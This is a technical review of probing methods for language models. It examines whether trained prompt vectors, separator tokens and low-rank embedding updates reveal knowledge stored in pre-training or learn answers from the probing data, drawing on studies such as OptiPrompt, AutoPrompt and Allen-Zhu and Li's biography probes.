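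Deeper models showed the same pattern. With a trained prefix of ten vectors, a 40-layer model reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, which combines two pre-training tasks. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which none of the pre-training tasks required. The small number of trained parameters does not explain such failures. In a four-layer model, a low-rank update reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix of 12 vectors with exactly as many parameters scored 0%.

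*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a similar limit with coin flips. Trained input vectors improved predictions on new tasks, but they could not make a model pre-trained on coins of every possible bias predict optimally when there were only two kinds of coin.

These results support using the ablation as a test of pre-training. If a model answers role questions well after only its separator has changed, its frozen blocks probably already had most of the necessary operations.

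### How do later layers get around the limit?

A trained vector at the very start of the input has nothing before it to attend to. The separator comes after the question and before the sentence, and in a left-to-right model this lets it carry information from one to the other:

1. In the first block, the separator attends to the words of the question. Its query comes from its own trained vector, so training can make it attend mainly to "who" and ignore "someone".
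2. Its hidden state after that block contains a mixture of the question words' value vectors.
3. In the second block, the words of the sentence attend to the separator. Its key and value now depend on the question, so it no longer contributes the same vector to every input.

The limit on relative attention applies to words that attend to the separator, not to the separator's own attention, so training can change how much the separator attends to each question word relative to the others. Training cannot change the question words' hidden states at any layer, because those words come before the separator and cannot attend to it.

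Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their results need not hold for trained input vectors placed after the content, because these vectors' states in deeper layers depend on what came before. They leave open whether this placement allows more than a prefix does.

Attention between the sentence's words can also change from the second block on, because the first block has already shifted those words' hidden states. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this for two attention layers with nothing between them. The new attention score between two words contains terms that each depend on only one of the words, but the term that compares the two is the pre-trained one, scaled. Full fine-tuning can change that comparison. If the relation between a noun and its verb requires such a comparison, the frozen blocks must supply it. Feed-forward layers complicate the calculation, so in real models this is a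 tendency rather than a theorem.

Experiments with text generation suggest that training only the separator is nonetheless a weak way to adapt a frozen model, because the separator is an input embedding and sits between two parts of the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced training vectors for every layer, found that performance dropped significantly when only the input embeddings were trained. It also found that the trained vectors worked less well between two parts of the input than at the start.

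### Is one token too narrow a channel?

Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the results for Tiny and Small to a "capacity bottleneck", since all adaptation to the task has to go through one trainable token and only two to four blocks. They do not take the results as evidence that these models lack role information.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information one vector can hold. For each text, the researchers placed a new trainable vector before the text and adjusted it until the frozen model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed, to separate its contribution from what the model could guess without it.

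| Model | Longest book passage, in tokens | Information from the vector, in bits | Longest string of random words, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 |

Pythia-160M is the most relevant model here because its vectors have 768 entries, as Medium's do. About 400 bits is more than enough to mark the boundary between a question and a sentence, but far too little to memorise the training data. At roughly 9 bits per answer, it would hold about 45 of the 11,318 training answers in the 2015 dataset. The comparison is loose, because reproducing a text and marking an answer are different tasks, but it shows the main strength of the ablation, which is that a separator can learn a short rule from the labels but can memorise very few of the labels themselves.

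The table also partly supports the bottleneck argument. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B are similar in size, but a vector supplied almost three times as much information to Llama. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of pre-training affects how well a model can use its input vectors, and Griffiths and Musolesi's models had little pre-training. Tarasov and colleagues cut pre-trained models down to their first few layers, fine-tuned them briefly to compensate for the removed layers, and found that capacity rose steadily with depth and width. Tiny has two blocks and vectors of 128 numbers, so its separator probably holds much less than 400 bits.

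Tarasov and colleagues also found that high capacity can be fragile. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of the tokens in 1,568-token passages when it received the correct preceding tokens at every step, but only 40% when it had to continue from its own output. By lengthening the passage one token at a time, they achieved perfect reproduction of about 1,438 tokens. The trained vectors also interfered with the model's other abilities, through their effects in the early layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell even when the original text was still in the input, and performance on text generation tasks collapsed almost completely. A separator that carries much less information would not necessarily cause this damage, but the results show that information stored in a vector is not always useful to the model.

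Kuratov and colleagues let the model generate one token at a time, whereas the answer head reads all positions after a single pass. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) tested a single pass. When the input was only copies of one trained vector, Llama-3.2-1B got just 45% of the tokens right in two-token texts. When the input was one vector followed by copies of a second, it could reproduce 256-token texts almost perfectly.

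This failure probably happened because the input contained nothing besides the text-specific vector, not because of a bottleneck. The second vector could stay the same for 256 different texts with little loss, provided the researchers tried enough random starting points, so one text-specific vector was enough once the input also contained a different vector. A role question already supplies many different tokens. Pythia-160M reproduced up to 45 tokens of natural text in this way, which again suggests that a model of Medium's width can get a fair amount of information from one vector.

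### Can one vector control a whole task?

A vector that selects an existing ability needs far less capacity than one that stores a text. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to the vocabulary of a frozen Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding. The training examples paired requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, with responses that had a certain property, such as flattery or brevity. Across seven properties, the word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, but for long answers it closed only 36%.

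Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared this method with low-rank updates to the attention layers of Mistral 7B. For answers that suit young children, a new word with 4,096 trained parameters closed 69% of the gap, while a low-rank update with 3.4 million closed 60%. They used the same settings for both methods and did not tune them for the update, so the comparison may be unfair to it. An ordinary English instruction closed 86% of the gap without any training, so the model could evidently give such answers already and the trained word only had to elicit them.

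The closest parallel to the semantic-role ablation is *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, by Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025). They trained either one prompt token or the whole embedding layer of the same frozen models. They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and translations with BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with a reference translation.

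| Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | Numbers trained | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Translations (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| One prompt token | 2,304 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Whole embedding layer | 590 million | 35.2 | 22.6 |

One prompt token in Gemma-2 happens to have exactly as many parameters as the separator and answer head in Medium. Training that token produced about 62% of the whole layer's gain on summaries and a better result than the whole layer on translations. In Medium, by contrast, also training the other embeddings raised the score from 31.6 to 44.7.

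This difference has two possible explanations. Medium may encode information about roles but respond poorly to a single trained vector, as the bottleneck argument implies. Or Gemma-2, which had already learned to follow instructions, may have needed only a signal to start summarising, while Medium may have lacked some of the required ability, which the additional embeddings supplied. The separator-only scores do not favour either explanation.

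Another weakness of the bottleneck argument is that information can pass between question and sentence without going through [SEP], the only trainable channel. Each word in the sentence can attend directly to "who" or "when" through the frozen attention heads. A small model that had learned to relate questions to the text that follows them would not need to send the question through the separator. Petrov and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from such failures, arguing that if a trained prefix fails at a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. Their prefixes act at every layer, though, so a failure with a single input vector is weaker evidence of a missing skill.

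Training more separators would help to settle whether a narrow channel is what limits Tiny. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of trained vectors, and 32 vectors were enough for Pythia-160M to reproduce 2,016 tokens. If the channel is the problem, eight trainable separators in a row should produce a gap between Tiny's pre-trained and random versions. If the gap stays near zero, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

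Another option is to add one trainable vector to the embedding of every token. Tavares and colleagues developed this method. With Gemma-2, it averaged 76% on five language-understanding tasks, compared with 57% for one prompt token and 69% for the unchanged model. Part of the prompt token's lower score was due to badly formatted answers. The shared vector affects the whole input, so it could help with an unfamiliar format, but it has no separate row to store a label for "dog" or "yesterday".

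### In which direction can the ablation err?

The ablation may hide information that pre-training put into the blocks. A new vector for [SEP] can give a model only limited help in interpreting the unusual wording of the questions. The information may also be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot read one position at a time. Medium's blocks may therefore encode more about roles than its 3.6-point gap shows.

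Training only the separator token may still allow some adaptation, because [SEP] is trained on the role labels. Suppose the separator learns to pick up "when" from the question and pass on a vector that raises the scores of dates. The embeddings of the date words are fixed, but pre-training has probably placed many of them close together, so one learned direction could raise all their scores. This rule would take few bits to encode and would apply to dates that never occurred in the probing data. It would use what the model learned about kinds of words in pre-training, but would not require the model to identify who did what to whom.

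Subtracting the random arm's score does not reliably remove this effect. Random blocks may be unable to pass on what the separator learns, just as an untrained GPT-2 made little use of the trained prefixes in *Probing via Prompting*, so most of the separator's adaptation can remain in the gap. If the random arm also started from random word vectors, training had no groups of similar words to exploit there either, and even 3.6 points may overstate what the blocks contribute.

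A run that also keeps [SEP] fixed and trains the answer head on the same questions as in the ablation would directly measure how much the separator contributes. The per-layer scores suggest that it contributes less than one point in Medium and about seven in Tiny, but only if those probes had comparable training data.

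## How did probes with low-rank embedding updates test their results?

The separator-only ablation limits which token's embedding can change. A low-rank update lets every token's embedding change, but only along a few shared directions. Allen-Zhu and Li built two probes on such updates in 2023 and added a third in 2024 with Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu. Their best evidence that an update had not supplied the answers was that the same kind of probe failed on a second pre-trained model.

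### A few shared directions

The update replaces the embedding matrix E with

E + AB

E has V rows, one per token, and d columns. A has V rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is the rank. E stays frozen, so training changes only A and B, which together hold r(V + d) numbers. The embedding of token t becomes

E[t] + A[t,1] B₁ + … + A[t,r] Bᵣ

where B₁ to Bᵣ are the rows of B. With r = 2, all tokens move within the same plane, and each token has two numbers of its own that determine where in the plane it goes.

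In GPT-2 small, V is about 50,256 and d is 768. A rank-2 update therefore has 2 × 50,256 + 2 × 768 = 102,048 trainable parameters.

| Update to the embeddings | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 (position probing) | 102,048 | 0.3% |
| Rank 8 (variable probing) | 408,192 | 1.1% |
| Rank 16 (query probing) | 816,384 | 2.1% |
| Full matrix | 38.6 million | 100% |

The rank-2 update has fewer parameters than some of the classifiers used with it. For example, a linear classifier that chooses among the 263 employers in the 2023 data has about 202,000 weights.

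### Three probes

Both 2023 probes test models that Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, usually in six sentences.

**Position probing** feeds the frozen model a biography and reads the last layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes first appears. At every position, linear classifiers try to predict all six attributes. If a classifier can predict the employer before the text mentions any attribute, the model must link the employer to the person's name.

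In **query probing**, the input is only the person's name between a starting and an ending token, and the classifier reads the hidden state at the ending token. Without the biography, the classifier can't get help from phrases such as "worked for".

**Variable probing** tests models pre-trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with many named quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio. The researchers cut off the text at a chosen point, append a quantity's name between two new tokens, [START] and [END], and read the last layer at [END]. One task is to predict whether quantity A depends on quantity B, and another is to predict whether A is necessary for the final answer. The other tasks are to predict whether the solution has already computed A, what A's value is, whether the next step could compute A, and whether A is both necessary and ready to compute ("necessary next").

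Of the three, variable probing is where updating the embeddings is most justified, because the [START] and [END] tokens were not in the pre-training data. Allen-Zhu and Li call the update arguably the minimum change needed for any non-trivial probe of this kind, but it can change the embeddings of all 50,000 tokens, not only the new ones.

Variable probing also differs from ordinary probing in that the frozen blocks process the appended name before the classifier reads anything, and they can attend back to the problem as they do so. A high score therefore shows only that the model can work out the property once it receives the name. It doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that the model computes dependencies before anyone asks a question.

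### The same update on a model that fails

Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained models of the same architecture on different versions of the biographies. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order. In the most varied versions, each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. All the models learned to predict the attributes in their own training text with well over 99% accuracy, and all received rank-2 updates of the same size.

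For the fixed-order model, the employer probe scored 1.2% to 2.4% at the positions before the university, the major and the birth city, and 99.5% immediately before the employer. Always guessing the most common answer scores 1.5%. For the model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe scored 99.9% from the first position. The table compares these models with three intermediate ones. The last column shows each model's accuracy on questions about half of the people after fine-tuning on questions about the other half.

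| Biographies per person | Employer probe, first position | Questions answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled once | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The 21.4% is less impressive than it looks because shuffling the sentences puts the employer first for about one person in six. For those people, the first position is also the one just before the answer.

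An untrained model would have been a poor control in this experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li drew most attributes at random, independently of the names, and trained the probes on half of the people, so what the embeddings learn about those people's employers doesn't help predict anyone else's. Because an untrained model holds no facts about the other people, it would score close to the 1.5% baseline on them even if its embeddings had adapted a great deal.

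The fixed-order model stores the facts, since it can complete every biography correctly, but it has no direct link from the name to the employer. The rank-2 update failed to make the 100,000 employers stored elsewhere in the model readable at the name. The blocks were trained, so random attention that passes on little of what the embeddings learn doesn't explain the failure. The classifier also reached 99.5% just before the answer, so it works on this model when the information is there.

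This makes it unlikely that the update created the other model's near-perfect scores, but it could still have contributed to them. Perhaps the varied biographies left the employer only partly readable at the name, and the update made it fully readable. A strict probe on the same model would measure that contribution, but the comparisons include no update smaller than rank 2. The inputs also differed somewhat, because each model was probed on biographies in the format it was pre-trained on.

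A variant of the experiment provides more evidence that the probes read facts from pre-training. In this variant, the birth date always came before the birth city, but the order was otherwise shuffled. The probe predicted the city much better at positions after the date. Dates and cities are unrelated across people, so the update could not have learned this from the labels. The model must have memorised each person's city partly through the date.

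The city of work is an exception because the employer determines it, and no such rule exists for the other attributes. In the fixed-order model, the probe for this city scored 69.1% at the position just before the employer, up from 13.0% one position earlier. The model might have linked the person to the city at that point, or the probe might have inferred the city from the employer. The hidden state there already revealed the employer, and the probe could have learned from its training labels which city goes with each employer.

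### Higher ranks and attention updates

If the scores depended on how much the embeddings could learn, a higher rank should raise them. Allen-Zhu and Li compared rank 2 with rank 4 for position probing and rank 16 with rank 64 for query probing. They concluded that the lower rank was sufficient in both cases, although the rank-64 update has about 3.3 million trainable parameters. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the rank-2 update contributed, because scores would also stay level from rank 2 to rank 4 if rank 2 already provided all the adaptation the task could use.

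They also added low-rank updates to the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so the blocks were no longer strictly frozen. This test mattered most for the models that had failed, but it did not significantly increase position-probing accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of ranks, because the probe still could not recover the facts when the failing model was given a new kind of adaptation.

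Rank mattered more when they fine-tuned the models to answer questions in words. There, a large embedding update seemed to help with the shift from biographies to questions, and they used rank 128 for most of these experiments. A rank high enough for one input format may therefore be too low for another.

### Do the arithmetic probes do better than guessing?

Raw accuracy is not very informative for two of the arithmetic tasks, because always answering "no" is right 83% of the time for dependency and 92% of the time for "necessary next". Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also report accuracy separately for cases where the right answer is "yes" and where it is "no". The table gives their results for problems that take 32 operations to solve and place the question after the description. The model they tested was pre-trained on problems that took at most 21 operations.

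| Task | Always "no" | Probe, when the answer is "yes" | Probe, when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A depends on B | 83% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| A is necessary next | 92% | 90.4% | 98.9% |

Always answering "no" would score zero in the third column, so the probes clearly do much better than guessing. On "necessary next", the probe missed almost a tenth of the "yes" cases even though its overall accuracy was 98.3%.

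Randomly initialised models with the same rank-8 update scored lower, and Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the signal came entirely or almost entirely from the pre-trained weights. This inference is weaker than the one in the biography experiment because it relies on an untrained baseline and because the labels follow a rule that also holds for new problems. Whether A depends on B can be worked out by following the chain of quantities in the text, so what an update learns from the training problems could help with the test problems. The 2024 work has no counterpart to the fixed-order model. Such a counterpart would be a model pre-trained on similar text that never learned to trace dependencies.

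Two other results partly fill the gap. First, the researchers probed each layer for whether a quantity was necessary, and grouped the quantities by their number of steps from the one in the question. Probes on shallow layers did well on nearby quantities, but distant ones required deeper layers. If the new embeddings had only marked certain words as likely to be necessary, the number of steps should have made little difference.

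Second, the probes repeated the model's own mistakes. When the researchers changed which quantity a problem asked about, the models became more likely to compute quantities they didn't need. On such problems with 32 operations, the probe for necessity was right 92.0% of the time overall, but only 23.6% of the time (370 of 1,566) for the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute. It labelled most of these "necessary". The update had trained on correct labels, so if it had learned the rule independently of the model, it should have been right about many of these quantities. The errors look more like those of a probe reading the model's faulty plan.

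This is good evidence, though not conclusive. The probe and the solution run through the same frozen blocks. Even if the update had learned a rule, applying it would require those blocks, so the probe and the solution could still fail on the same confusing problems.

### Low rank does not mean little learning

A low rank limits the number of directions in which the embeddings can move, but each token keeps its own coefficients. Even with a single direction and 50,000 words, training can move each "yes" word one way and each "no" word the other. A rank-1 update could therefore store the random labels of a control task, as long as the frozen layers pass that direction on to the probe.

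In principle, rank 2 is enough to separate even many labels. Suppose the words for 100 labels lie on a circle, with 3.6 degrees between neighbouring labels, and each label's weight vector points towards its own place. The score w·h is then always highest for the right label. Real hidden states are too noisy for such a precise arrangement to survive many layers.

Variable probing used a very large amount of training data. In *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems* (2024), a sequel that uses the same probe to detect errors in solutions, Allen-Zhu, Li and their co-authors calculate that the probe trained on half as many tokens as pre-training for the easier problems and a quarter as many for the harder ones. With 256 inputs per step and 100,000 steps, it trained on 25.6 million labelled inputs for the easier problems, or more than 60 for each number in the rank-8 update. The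 probe could not memorise that many inputs individually, but that much data is ideal for learning a general rule, which is the greater worry when the test problems follow the same rule.

In the sequel, the researchers acknowledge that this is "a lot of finetune samples" and introduce a second version of the probe, trained on only 0.25% as many tokens as were used in pre-training. To compensate, they raised the embedding rank to 32 and added rank-2 updates to the query and value matrices of all 12 layers, so the blocks were no longer frozen. This version has about 1.7 million trainable parameters besides the classifier, roughly four times as many as the original update. Neither version limits both the data and the number of parameters. A rank-8 run on the smaller dataset would do so, and would show more clearly how accessible the information is.

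Low-rank updates have limits, even with plenty of data. The sequel also tested whether they could teach models pre-trained only on correct solutions to correct their own errors as they write. Updates of up to rank 256 in attention and rank 512 in the embeddings brought no significant improvement, although a rank-8 embedding update was enough to detect errors. This contrast fits the view that error detection was close to what the model already computed. The comparison is loose, however, because writing a corrected solution is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer.

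### A later study in which the random model did learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, applied variable probing with a rank-4 update to Qwen2.5-7B and models derived from it. They asked how much a model's internal representation of a problem, before it writes anything, improves with further training for reasoning. In most tests, the gain over the base model was under five percentage points, although the accuracy of written answers rose far more. Each model received its own update, so adaptation may have narrowed the differences between them.

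They defend the probe partly by reporting that a randomly initialised model did no better than always choosing the most common answer. This is roughly true for 13 of their 16 tests, where the random model was within four points of that baseline, but not for the multiple-choice version of MuseD, a set of logic problems. Each problem lists premises such as "All S are Q" and asks which of four relations holds between two of the terms: all are, all are not, some are, or some are not.

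| MuseD, multiple choice | Most common answer | Random model | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises in order | 25.0% | 57.2% | 100% |
| Premises shuffled | 25.0% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Shuffled, with irrelevant premises | 25.0% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

The random model probably used word cues. In a valid chain of this kind, the conclusion is negative exactly when one of the premises is negative. When every premise is needed, the word "not" therefore rules out two of the four answers, which raises the accuracy of guessing from 25% to 50%. A premise that begins "There exists one" narrows the choice further. With irrelevant premises, both cues become unreliable and the random model's score drops by about 20 points. A rank-4 update in an untrained network was evidently enough to learn much of these cues from 20,000 labelled examples.

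The pre-trained model could use the same cues, perhaps more fully, so its two perfect scores are weak evidence that it reasons through the premises. The 89.1% with irrelevant premises is stronger evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the probe's own parameters are too few to produce high accuracy. Suppose that the yes-or-no labels of N training examples are random and that the trainable parameters can hold P bits. Then the expected training accuracy is at most

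1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N)

The derivation is sound, but the limit doesn't constrain the results at the sizes they used. With N = 20,000, the limit reaches 100% once P is about 14,400 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 numbers each, so a two-way classifier and the four shared directions of the update already contain about 21,500 numbers. At 0.7 bits each, these would exceed 14,400 bits even before counting each token's own coefficients.

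The assumption that the labels are random is a bigger problem. Random labels can only be memorised one by one, which takes about one bit each. But the answer to a logic problem follows from its text, so a rule that takes far fewer than 20,000 bits to store could fit every example and also work on new ones. High accuracy therefore doesn't imply that the model's pre-trained weights already represented the labels. The random model's scores on MuseD show how much a small update can learn without pre-trained weights.

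## What did trained prompt vectors learn in tests of factual knowledge?

Training five input vectors per type of fact raised a frozen BERT's score on a test of factual knowledge from 31.1% to 47.6%. Some of that gain came from learning which answers were common in the training data, rather than from information already in BERT. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed both results five years before Griffiths and Musolesi's study.

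### Better prompts for the same model

LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. Each relation has a hand-written template, which turns this example into "Dante was born in ___". BERT, which was pre-trained largely to fill in hidden words, predicts the missing word. Its answer counts as correct if it gives "Florence" a higher probability than any other word. Zhong and colleagues used 34,039 facts from 41 relations, all with single-token answers.

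BERT scored 31.1% with the hand-written templates. Petroni and colleagues treated this as a lower bound on BERT's knowledge, because a different wording might work better. Other researchers then searched for better wordings, using other facts from the same relations as training data.

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for five tokens to place between the subject and the blank. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement token would most increase the probability of the right answers. Its prompts scored 42.2%.

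OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own method, does not require the prompt to consist of real tokens. The input is

[subject] v₁ v₂ v₃ v₄ v₅ ___

where v₁ to v₅ are trainable vectors, 3,840 numbers in all. For each relation, training on 800 facts adjusts these vectors to make the right answers more probable, while all of BERT's weights stay fixed. The best version starts from the embeddings of the words in the hand-written template. It scored 48.6%.

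Trained prompts did worse than hand-written ones on the two relations between countries or regions and their capitals. The hand-written prompts scored 68.0%, compared with 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 59.6% for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts retrieve capitals accurately and that training has trouble finding them. But these are also the relations in which each answer belongs to only one subject, so knowing which answers are common doesn't help.

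### How can one fact help to guess another?

None of the test facts occur in the training data, but the training answers can still help predict the test answers. Zhong and colleagues tested this by fitting two simple classifiers to the training facts, without any language model. One classifier always gave a relation's most common training answer and scored 17.3% on average. This works because one answer is very common in some relations. For example, the answer to 72% of the questions about continents is Antarctica.

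The other classifier, naive Bayes, also counts the words in the subject's name. It chooses the answer o with the highest

score(o) = P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …

where P(o) is the share of training facts with that answer, and P(w | o) is how often the word w appears in the names that go with it. Every count starts at one, so that a new word doesn't reduce a score to zero.

Suppose the training facts include twice as many Honda products as BMW products, and "BMW" appears in the names of 20 BMW products but no Honda products. For "BMW M Coupe", naive Bayes starts with odds of 2 to 1 for Honda. The word "BMW" favours BMW by about 21 to 1, so the final odds are roughly 10 to 1 for BMW. On the manufacturer relation, naive Bayes scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for always guessing the most common answer. Naive Bayes averaged 24.6% over all relations.

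Fixed templates can benefit from such cues too. The hand-written template scored 85.5% on manufacturers, where BERT can often copy the answer from the product's name. But a lucky guess from a fixed template relies on an association learned in pre-training, while one from a trained prompt may rely on an association learned from the probing data.

### Why did the random controls miss so much?

Zhong and colleagues then trained prompts on two altered versions of BERT. One had random weights throughout, and the other kept the pre-trained blocks but had random token embeddings, which also serve as BERT's output weights. Neither version can contain facts about the people and places in the test, so every correct answer must come from the prompts' training data or from a cue in the input. The averages for the altered versions are calculated from the published scores for each relation.

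| Prompt | Pre-trained BERT | Random embeddings only | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |

OptiPrompt could clearly learn from the training labels. When all of the language model's weights were random, almost all of OptiPrompt's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. An exception was the relation for which languages people speak, where it answered English for some people and French for others and scored 25.3%.

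AutoPrompt's prompts can learn from the training data, despite its 0% score. On pre-trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For the position a person held, it found "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. This raised accuracy from 8.0% to 27.2%, but only because about 27% of the right answers are "bishop". Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that contained proper nouns or the answers themselves.

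The random control therefore understated what AutoPrompt could learn. AutoPrompt could learn from the labels that "bishop" was a good answer, and it could get pre-trained BERT to produce that answer by using words such as "consecrated", which BERT associates with bishops. A random network has no such associations, so, as with the semantic-role models, the same training can greatly improve a pre-trained model's results without improving a random one's.

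Five tokens can also convey a common answer, even though they can store very little. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, they hold at most 75 bits, and specifying one answer takes about 15.

Zhong and colleagues presume that AutoPrompt failed on the random model because the search was too difficult. A coin-flip experiment in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* suggests that real tokens may also have too little influence on an untrained network. Six trained vectors made an untrained transformer predict the flips fairly well. The researchers also tried every sequence of six real tokens, and none worked. There were only two tokens to choose from, so the comparison with BERT is loose. Trained vectors had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, even though LSTMs and transformers behaved very similarly once pre-trained. A random control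 can therefore look reassuring because of the architecture or the search method, even when the trained model could learn a lot from the labels.

Subtracting the random scores would misleadingly suggest that AutoPrompt uncovers more of BERT's knowledge than OptiPrompt, because AutoPrompt would keep all of its 42.2 points and OptiPrompt only 32.0. The same problem weakens one of Zhong and colleagues' inferences. They suggest that the larger version of BERT may store 1% or 2% more of the facts, because OptiPrompt scored higher on it than on the smaller version when both were pre-trained, but not when both were random. The larger pre-trained model might instead be better at exploiting the training data.

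### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts by whether they could be predicted from the training data. They called a fact "easy" if naive Bayes got it right, or if either altered version of BERT did after full fine-tuning on the training facts, and "hard" otherwise. The scores are averages over relations.

| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
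| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points over the hand-written templates on easy facts and 8.7 points on hard ones. Weighted by the number of facts, nearly two-thirds of its improvement came from easy facts. For AutoPrompt, easy facts accounted for about five-sixths of the improvement.

The split between easy and hard facts reveals prompts that merely repeat a common answer. On the positions that athletes play, AutoPrompt raised accuracy from the hand-written template's 0.5% to 41.7%, but its prompt nearly always produced "midfielder". It got 100% of the easy facts right and none of the hard ones, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that BERT had stored much about athletes that the template failed to retrieve. OptiPrompt got 99.5% of the easy facts and 4.3% of the hard ones right.

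A correct answer to a hard question doesn't prove that BERT had stored the fact. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to predict such facts from the training data. For example, only 2 of the 702 facts about capitals count as easy, yet OptiPrompt got about 83 of the 702 right (11.8%) on the BERT with random embeddings. The model probably copied part of the subject's name, as in "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo". The easy/hard split missed these facts because it relies on fine-tuning and naive Bayes, not on what trained prompts achieve in the altered models.

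A prompt can also combine a learned rule with more general knowledge stored in the model. BERT predicted "Canada" as William Lyon Mackenzie King's place of work with the hand-written template, and "Ottawa", the right answer, with OptiPrompt. BERT may have stored the fact that King worked in Ottawa, or the trained vectors may have made it more likely to predict capital cities, in which case it needed only the fact that King was Canadian.

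The split can be unfair in the other direction too, because BERT may well encode many of the easy facts. It got 94.7% of the easy manufacturer facts right with a hand-written template, which needed no training.

### A prefix that passed one control and failed the other

*Probing via Prompting* used trained prompts to probe for grammar and meaning. It trains only a prefix of vectors, and even the output vectors that represent the labels stay fixed at random values. For semantic roles, the prefix reached 85.5% accuracy on pre-trained GPT-2, compared with 77.4% for a linear probe. On an untrained GPT-2, the prefix scored 33.4%, the same as always guessing the most common role. The linear probe reached 48.0% on the untrained model.

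The researchers concluded that a prefix learns much less about the task by itself than an ordinary probe does. AutoPrompt's results and the prefix's high score on the control task with random part-of-speech labels both show why this inference is weak. The researchers noticed the conflict but trusted the random model, because the control score also depends on the network. But the prefix must have learned the random labels from the probing data, even if it needed pre-trained layers to do so.

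They acknowledge that the prefix might learn the task itself, and suggest that noise in a random network hinders the prefix's training. It is unclear how much this affected the semantic-role score, because that probe used 20 vectors per layer instead of 200 and the control task covered only parts of speech.

### Can a better prompt reveal real knowledge?

A gain from training a prompt may still be real, because a fixed prompt can miss a fact that the model has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small language model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model gave the right answer 99.5% of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is", but never when prompted with "- Capital of X:".

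The researchers then added one fixed vector to the hidden state just before the answer, and accuracy with the second wording rose from 0% to 92.1%. A vector derived from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well (91.0%), so the vector must have helped the model retrieve the capitals without containing them.

A trained prompt could have the same effect, so it is plausible that some of OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on hard facts reflects real knowledge. Testing this would require training prompts on some of the invented countries and scoring them on the others. If the capitals are all different and unrelated to the countries' names, neither common answers nor word cues can raise the score.

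Inspecting the trained vectors is unlikely to show what they learned. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) studied 256 vectors trained to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself that had been trained further in reasoning. The vectors moved the frozen model's predictions most of the way towards those of the other version, mainly by making it check intermediate results. However, the vectors could not be read as words, and written instructions with the same intent did not have the same effect.

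### How do newer tests avoid the problem?

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of factual probing, left open whether optimised prompts score higher because they leak new knowledge into the model. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) addressed this by querying models with the prompt alone, without a subject, and correcting for the answers the prompt favoured. After this correction, the best optimised prompts scored close to hand-written ones. This suggests that their advantage came mainly from fitting the test's answer distribution. OptiPrompt's results on hard facts support a less pessimistic conclusion.

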